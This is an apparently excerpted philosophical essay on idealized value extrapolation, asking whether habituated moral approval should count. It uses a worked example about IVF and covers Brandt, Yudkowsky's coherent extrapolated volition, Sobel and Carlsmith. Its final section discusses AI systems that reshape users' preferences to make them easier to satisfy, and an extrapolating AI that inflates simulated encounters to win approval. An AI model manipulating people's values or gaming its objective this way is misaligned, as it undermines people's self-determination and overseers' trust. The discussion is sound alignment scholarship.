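
The interviewer can only tell Ruth where her approval of IVF came from and see how she reacts. Someone extrapolating Ruth's values can imagine a Ruth who knows this for certain, along with every other relevant fact, and who has had time to think. If this Ruth still approves of IVF, and only because familiarity wore down her objection, the extrapolator has to decide whether her approval counts. Philosophers developed idealized extrapolation mainly to explain what is good for a person, and it later became a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at.

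### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt tests desires and aversions with a procedure he calls "cognitive psychotherapy", which resembles treatment for a phobia. A person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when they could affect what she wants. Nobody may praise or reward her, appeal to authority or put her in a relaxed mood, because any change should come from the facts alone. Brandt counts a desire or aversion as rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise. For example, someone who fears all dogs because one bit her would keep reminding herself that few dogs bite. If her fear would then disappear, it is irrational.

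Brandt also describes origins that make a desire suspect. The desire may depend on a false belief, or a child may have absorbed it from other people's attitudes without any experience of the thing itself. It may generalize from an untypical example, as the fear of dogs does, or it may be exaggerated by early deprivation. But a suspect origin doesn't make a desire irrational by itself. Ruth's approval of IVF would pass Brandt's test if she still approved after reminding herself, vividly and often, that she approves only because she has heard of it so many times.

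The same procedure might make her 1975 aversion to IVF fade even if none of the facts counted against it, because thinking about IVF repeatedly and vividly is close to what desensitization requires. Brandt's ban on relaxation excludes one technique that therapists use, but he can't ban repetition because it is part of his own procedure.

Repetition can also create aversions. The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected that vividly picturing what goes on in people's digestive tracts might stop him from enjoying meals in company, but it wouldn't make dining with friends irrational. So Brandt's test may partly measure how a feeling responds to being dwelt on, rather than whether there is a good reason for it.

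### Full-information accounts

Brandt's theory is what Norlin (1995) calls a full-information account of the good. Such accounts identify a person's good, roughly, with whatever she would want for herself after gaining a complete understanding of her situation and of the lives open to her, by imagining those lives as well as by learning the facts about them. Rosati (1995) calls them "Ideal Advisor" accounts and counts Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Peter Railton and Brandt among their sources.

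The appeal of these accounts is easiest to see when the missing information is an ordinary fact. In an example from Loeb (1995), someone wants to see a man hanged, then learns that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. The desire disappears, and this looks like progress. Ruth's belief that IVF would damage children could be corrected in the same way.

In Railton's version, the test is what the informed person would want her ordinary self to want. The informed person is therefore an advisor, and her advice can differ from her own reactions. A surgeon who no longer minds the sight of blood may still tell a visitor not to watch the operation. Similarly, an advisor who has become completely indifferent to the loss of embryos could tell Ruth not to trust that indifference.

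Whether a fully informed advisor would tell Ruth to discount her approval of IVF depends on more than information. Suppose two advisors both know that familiarity produced her approval. One thinks people should get used to harmless novelties, and the other thinks nobody should let television settle a moral question. They would give Ruth opposite advice based on the same facts. A full-information account specifies that the advisor must know where an attitude came from, but not what she should make of it. These accounts also concern what is good for a person, so using them to decide whether IVF is permissible extends them to another subject.

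### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal for a superintelligent AI that wouldn't depend on its programmers having the right morality. The AI would first work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree, and leave options open where it can't predict them. He presented this as a starting point, which the extrapolated wishes could replace.

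He explains the basic idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

A second example is a debunking argument. Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve needs to be stopped because he hurts people. The history of Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve and that the rest is rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he would be horrified by his decision if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

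Ruth's approval has a similar history, since she might object to IVF again without the effects of familiarity. But Fred already rejects hatred as a reason for killing. If Ruth has no objection to forming opinions through familiarity, removing its effects would change her opinion without correcting it by her own standards.

Yudkowsky's proposal makes the endorsement test part of the procedure. A person's volition should include only the desires she would want it to include, so the AI determines whether Ruth wants her approval counted before it works out what she wants overall. Yudkowsky sees that this rule could become circular, and he says that nobody can define a quality by asking what she would think if she already had more of it. The extrapolation has to start with the person as she is, add knowledge, and use the result to guide the next step. Ruth would therefore be better informed when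 she first decides whether to count her approval, but just as used to IVF.

Yudkowsky also wants the extrapolation to find practices that seem as normal to people now as slavery once did, but that they would come to see as crimes. One of his candidates is keeping chimpanzees in cages. This requires moral growth to undo the effects of familiarity. But he is wary of giving people in the past a veto over the future. Someone from the America of 1800 would be horrified by much of the America of 2000, and he notes that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. So he treats neither a feeling that something is normal nor horror at something strange as decisive.

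### Acquaintance that habituates

All three procedures give the idealized person more acquaintance with the options than she has in life, and acquaintance habituates people. A critic who thinks twenty years of news and television drama distorted Ruth's judgment has little reason to be reassured by an idealized Ruth who has lived through IVF a thousand times in simulation.

Suppose that the extrapolator measures aversion in points, and that Ruth's aversion to some option starts at 10. Each simulated encounter reduces it by 20%, and she accepts the option once her aversion is below 4. Her aversion after n encounters is 10 × 0.8ⁿ:

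| Encounters | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.12 | 4.10 | 3.28 |

She accepts the option after the fifth encounter, whatever the option is. A much stronger aversion only takes longer to wear off. If it started at 100, she would accept the option after fifteen encounters, which is very few for a procedure that might simulate whole lives. The extrapolator would learn how long the simulation had run but nothing about the option.

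Now suppose that 5 of the 10 points rest on a reason that doesn't fade, such as a firm belief that the option violates someone's rights. Ruth's aversion is then 5 + 5 × 0.8ⁿ, which never falls to 5, so she never accepts the option. If the reason accounted for only 3 points, she would accept it after nine encounters. That might be the correct result, since by her own standard 3 points are not enough to reject anything.

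The figures are invented, and the repetition experiments found far smaller changes. But vivid simulated experience is more intense than a text message, and nobody knows how it would affect people's feelings. The example shows that an extrapolator can't infer that an objection was mistaken just because it wore off.

It also suggests the remedy of letting aversions fade and seeing what remains. This works only if good reasons don't fade, and some probably do. Ruth might object to discarding embryos because of how she feels when she thinks about it, and have no principle to support her objection. If that feeling responds to something important, the simulation will destroy it along with her unease at the unfamiliar. A bad reason can also last. People who believe that IVF children have no souls may go on believing it however many they meet.

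An extrapolator could try to give Ruth the facts without the encounters. Gwern's LessWrong survey of this literature, *Against utilitarianism*, describes a dissertation in which Anton Tupa argues that a judge can assess a life from facts about it, without taking up the viewpoint of the person living it. Ruth could then read that 300 couples had children and that 2,000 embryos were discarded, without picturing any of them. But some facts about a life may be available only to people who experience it, such as what it is like to want a child and not be able to have one. If so, Ruth has to either miss those facts or risk habituation.

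### Rosati and Sobel on the order of experiences

If the idealized person has to experience the options, she has to experience them in some order, and the order may affect what she thinks of them. Rosati raises this problem for the Ideal Advisor. Living a life changes a person's character and concerns, so the advisor starts each new life with a character and concerns shaped by the earlier ones. Rosati doubts that one person could appreciate all these lives from a single point of view.

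Extending the decay example shows how much order could matter. Ruth now faces two strange technologies, A and B, and starts with an aversion of 10 to each. She has three encounters with one and then three with the other, and gives her verdict on each as soon as its encounters end. Suppose also that half of any reduction in aversion carries over to the technology she hasn't met yet, because she is getting used to strangeness in general. If A comes first, her aversion to it falls to 5.12 and she rejects it. Half of that 4.88 drop carries over to B, so her aversion to B starts at 7.56 and falls to 3.87, and she accepts it. If B comes first, she accepts A and rejects B, even though she has had the same experiences in both cases.

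In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, David Sobel considers two ways one person could experience many lives. On the serial model, she lives them one after another and remembers them all. But then she can't find out what a life is like for someone who knows nothing else. Sobel's example is an Amish person who doesn't know what other options society offers. Someone who remembers many other lives won't experience Amish life in the same way. Similarly, once the idealized Ruth has lived several lives in which IVF is ordinary, she can no longer experience it as unfamiliar.

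On the amnesia model, Ruth forgets each life before she begins the next, and all her memories return at the end. She would encounter IVF as if for the first time in every life, which seems to be what an extrapolator would want. But removing her memories might not remove the habituation, since the mere exposure effect doesn't seem to require that people notice the exposure. The extrapolator would then have to reset her feelings as well.

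Suppose amnesia completely resets Ruth's reaction between encounters, so that her aversion is 10 in each of five encounters with the option. When her memories return, her aversion might be 3.28, as it would be after five ordinary encounters, or it might be 10 because she remembers being appalled five times. She could also remember lives in which she had grown up with the option and never minded it. Sobel objects that her judgments from different lives can conflict, and that the model doesn't determine which should prevail when she remembers them all.

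Gwern replies that Sobel demands too much by assuming that the idealized judge must never err. Every moral theory would fail by that standard, because any agent can meet a case that it can't work out. In a master's thesis that Gwern summarizes, Stephen Campbell similarly argues that people know which ice cream flavours they prefer even though they can't rank them with perfect precision. According to Murphy (1999), a theory that required less than full information might escape Sobel's objection.

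These replies work well against random errors, which tend to cancel out. But habituation would push the idealized Ruth's verdicts on nearly every strange option towards acceptance, and judging more cases wouldn't correct a consistent bias. Requiring less information would reduce the bias, but someone would then have to decide how much information Ruth needs. That decision could change her verdict, since in the decay example she rejects the option after four encounters and accepts it after five.

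### Five policies

An extrapolator who finds that the idealized Ruth's approval comes from habituation could treat that approval in five ways. The table shows the result of each policy for the two aversions from the decay example, after eight encounters.

| Policy | The whole aversion fades | 5 points don't fade |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the verdict | Accept | Reject |
| Delete it | No verdict | Reject |
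| Restore the earlier verdict | Reject | Reject |
| Weight it by reliability | Depends on what the encounters taught her | Reject, if the reason is a good one |
| Keep what survives a change of order | Accept | Reject |

All five can reject the option if half of the aversion rests on a lasting reason. They disagree about what to do when an objection simply disappears.

Keeping the verdict spares the extrapolator from overruling anyone. If moral truth depends on attitudes, there may also be no separate fact for Ruth to be wrong about. But under this policy, whoever decides how many encounters to simulate decides what she accepts.

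Deleting the verdict avoids this, since approval that comes from exposure would then count for nothing. But familiarity helped form most of what people value, including their attachment to their families and hometowns. An extrapolator who deleted every value formed this way might have little left to extrapolate. Deleting only the bad cases requires a standard, and Yudkowsky argues that such a standard is itself a human judgment, which the extrapolation should include. His example is someone who prefers compassion to hatred and so extrapolates only compassion.

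Restoring the verdict Ruth held before exposure assumes that first reactions are better. The symmetry objection applies most directly to this policy. If we applied the policy to everyone, it would bring back disgust at interracial marriage. It also can't apply to people who grew up with IVF and so never had an earlier verdict.

Weighting a verdict by its reliability avoids these extremes. As in the Bayesian example, approval based on feedback counts for more than approval based on bare exposure. The extrapolator then needs signs of reliability. Michael Huemer proposes several in *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008), where he argues that people should rely on moral intuitions but revise them more than most intuitionists have done. He recommends looking for a large body of intuitions that fit together, and distrusting an intuition if:

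- it is peculiar to one culture, or approves of the practices of one's own society and condemns those of others
- it favours behaviour that would have helped our ancestors to reproduce, especially if it fits badly with other intuitions
- it favours oneself over other people

He gives more weight to formal intuitions, such as the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Neither natural selection nor culture seems likely to have biased people in favour of such a principle.

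By these criteria, the extrapolator should be somewhat suspicious of Ruth's approval, because it favours a practice of her own society. It would deserve more trust if people in countries without IVF clinics came to the same view after learning how the children fared. Her aversion in 1975 is also suspect, because feelings about sex and conception are an obvious place to look for the influence of natural selection. A formal principle such as consistency is less exposed to both biases. For example, many naturally conceived embryos never implant in the womb, and Ruth could ask whether she regards their loss as comparable to the loss of embryos in IVF and, if not, what the difference is. She can answer without consulting how strange IVF feels.

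The best objection to weighting verdicts by reliability is that there must be something for them to be reliable about. Huemer can meet this objection because he is an objectivist. David Enoch, in a 2005 passage that a reader quotes in the comments on Gwern's survey, compares idealization to checking a watch's batteries. The check makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be right and there would be no reason to check. So someone who believes that Ruth's idealized attitudes determine what is valuable for her can't justify discounting one of them as unreliable in this sense. They could still object that the attitude conflicts with Ruth's other values or depends on a false belief about how the children fare.

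The extrapolator can filter out verdicts that depend on order without relying on an independent moral truth. It runs the simulation many times with the options in different orders and keeps only the verdicts that never change. This would exclude Ruth's verdicts on A and B, which depended entirely on which she met first. It also fits Yudkowsky's treatment of unpredictable results, which he calls "spread". If the extrapolated wishes differ too much between runs, he holds that the AI should not guess.

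But if Ruth has at least five encounters with each technology, she accepts both A and B in either order. The verdicts agree because habituation is complete in every run. To detect this, the extrapolator would have to vary the number of encounters as well as their order, and compare a Ruth who has encountered the technology twice with one who has encountered it fifty times. If more encounters with no new information make her more accepting, the extra acceptance comes from exposure. This comparison can identify the habituated part of a verdict without assuming anything about moral truth, but it can't show whether removing that part improves the verdict.

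Where the two Ruths disagree and there is no feedback to explain why, an AI could leave the question to actual people. This is easier when waiting does little harm. Yudkowsky once suggested requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, though he came to regard this rule as a possible result of extrapolating people's wishes rather than part of the starting procedure. The rule would also favour the earlier verdict whenever the new technology needs permission, because being told to wait can be much the same as being refused, as it is for a couple hoping to have IVF.

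### Whether any idealization is privileged

All five policies assume that some way of idealizing Ruth would give the right answer. Joe Carlsmith doubts this in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). He discusses the view that something is valuable for a person because she would value it if she were idealized in a certain way, and asks what makes any particular way the right one.

The question hardly arises for an imaginary robot with the goal "maximize paperclips" written in its program, because anyone can give it more knowledge and check that the goal stays the same. Human beings have no such written goal, only a mixture of conflicting feelings, habits and principles that idealization is supposed to turn into a definite set of values. On this view, the idealization procedure determines what a person's real values are, so nobody can test a procedure by checking whether it preserved them.

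Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing a procedure and finds a problem with each:

- The choice could be independent of what the person thinks, with full information as the obvious candidate. But if knowing some facts doesn't tell her what to value, knowing all of them won't either.
- It could follow her actual views about how to reflect. These may conflict, and she would have no way to discover that they were mistaken.
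- It could follow the views she would have after idealization. But this is circular, and many bad procedures would pass. Someone whom a procedure had brainwashed could sincerely approve of the procedure.

The last problem also arose for the contented wife and for Ruth's tolerance of familiarity. A long enough simulation might make Ruth accept IVF and also believe that the simulation was a good way to judge it.

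Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Someone who cares about others learns that it would have this effect on her. She can see the book as brainwashing or as showing her something she has missed, and she knows she would take the second view after reading it. Knowing this doesn't tell her whether to read it. Ruth in 1975 would be in the same position if someone correctly predicted that she would get used to IVF.

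Carlsmith also discusses a possible test for illegitimate influence: whether a process would have worked whatever its content. By this test, you shouldn't be persuaded by a speaker who could persuade you of anything. Habituation looks illegitimate too, since in the decay example five encounters are enough to get people used to any option. But as he points out, people would also have become attached to a different home town if they had grown up there, and few would call that attachment illegitimate. The test seems better suited to opinions about what is permissible than to attachments, because loving one's own town doesn't imply that other people are wrong to love theirs.

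One could reply that we don't need to know which procedure is best if almost every reasonable way of idealizing Ruth leads to the same verdict. Carlsmith accepts that this may be true of some values. Nearly all of these procedures would presumably condemn torturing animals for fun, but they would disagree when the verdict depends on how long the simulation runs. Carlsmith also accepts that a person can treat the verdicts of her possible idealized selves as advice even where they differ, but he doubts that they have authority over her beyond what she gives them.

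If Carlsmith is right, anyone who discounts Ruth's habituated approval is deciding what kind of influence should be allowed to shape a person's values, not just making a technical correction. Ruth could make that decision for herself, but an AI that made it for everyone would be imposing one answer to a disputed question.

### Legitimate value change in work on AI

AI researchers face a more practical version of this problem, because AI systems can change what people want while trying to give them what they want. In her essays on the "value change problem" (2023), Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others not, and that advanced AI could influence how they change. AI might cause illegitimate changes, for instance by undermining people's ability to determine their own values, or it might prevent legitimate ones by holding people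 to the values they have already expressed. Discounting every habituated verdict would reduce the first risk but increase the second.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues modeled the problem mathematically, representing a person whose preferences change over time, partly because of what an AI system does. They compared eight ways of defining what the system should aim at, several of which resemble the policies for Ruth. A system that serves the preferences a person ends up with has an incentive to give her preferences that are easy to satisfy. A system that serves her initial preferences ignores anything she later learns. A system could also act only in ways that are better than doing nothing by the standards of all the preferences she might have, but this can rule out almost every action. They found that each of the eight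 either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious, and concluded that there may be no straightforward solution.

An extrapolating AI would face the same incentive. If it succeeds whenever people's extrapolated values approve of its plans, it does better by simulating more encounters with those plans. Someone with no stake in the verdict would therefore have to set the number of encounters before the AI proposes anything.

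In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that we shouldn't expect most of humanity to converge on the right moral view, even after reflection. They place more hope in bargaining between people who still disagree. Bargaining doesn't require anyone to decide which of Ruth's attitudes is authentic, but it gives weight to whatever views people bring, so habituated verdicts can shape the agreement without being examined.

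Companies that build AI systems have to state the values they want those systems to have before philosophers settle these questions. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, describing the character and values it wants the model to have. The constitution uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense, with whatever status the correct theory of ethics gives them, and leaves open whether ethics depends on people's attitudes or culture. It therefore doesn't commit to idealized extrapolation, and it contains no rule for deciding how much Ruth's approval should count.

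Claude's constitution states that Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's rational agency, and it treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This is close to Colburn's idea of a covert influence, which stops working once the person knows about it. The rule applies well to deliberate persuasion but less clearly to the habituation that comes from use, since a person who talks to an AI system every day may get used to relying on it without the system doing anything it would need to hide.
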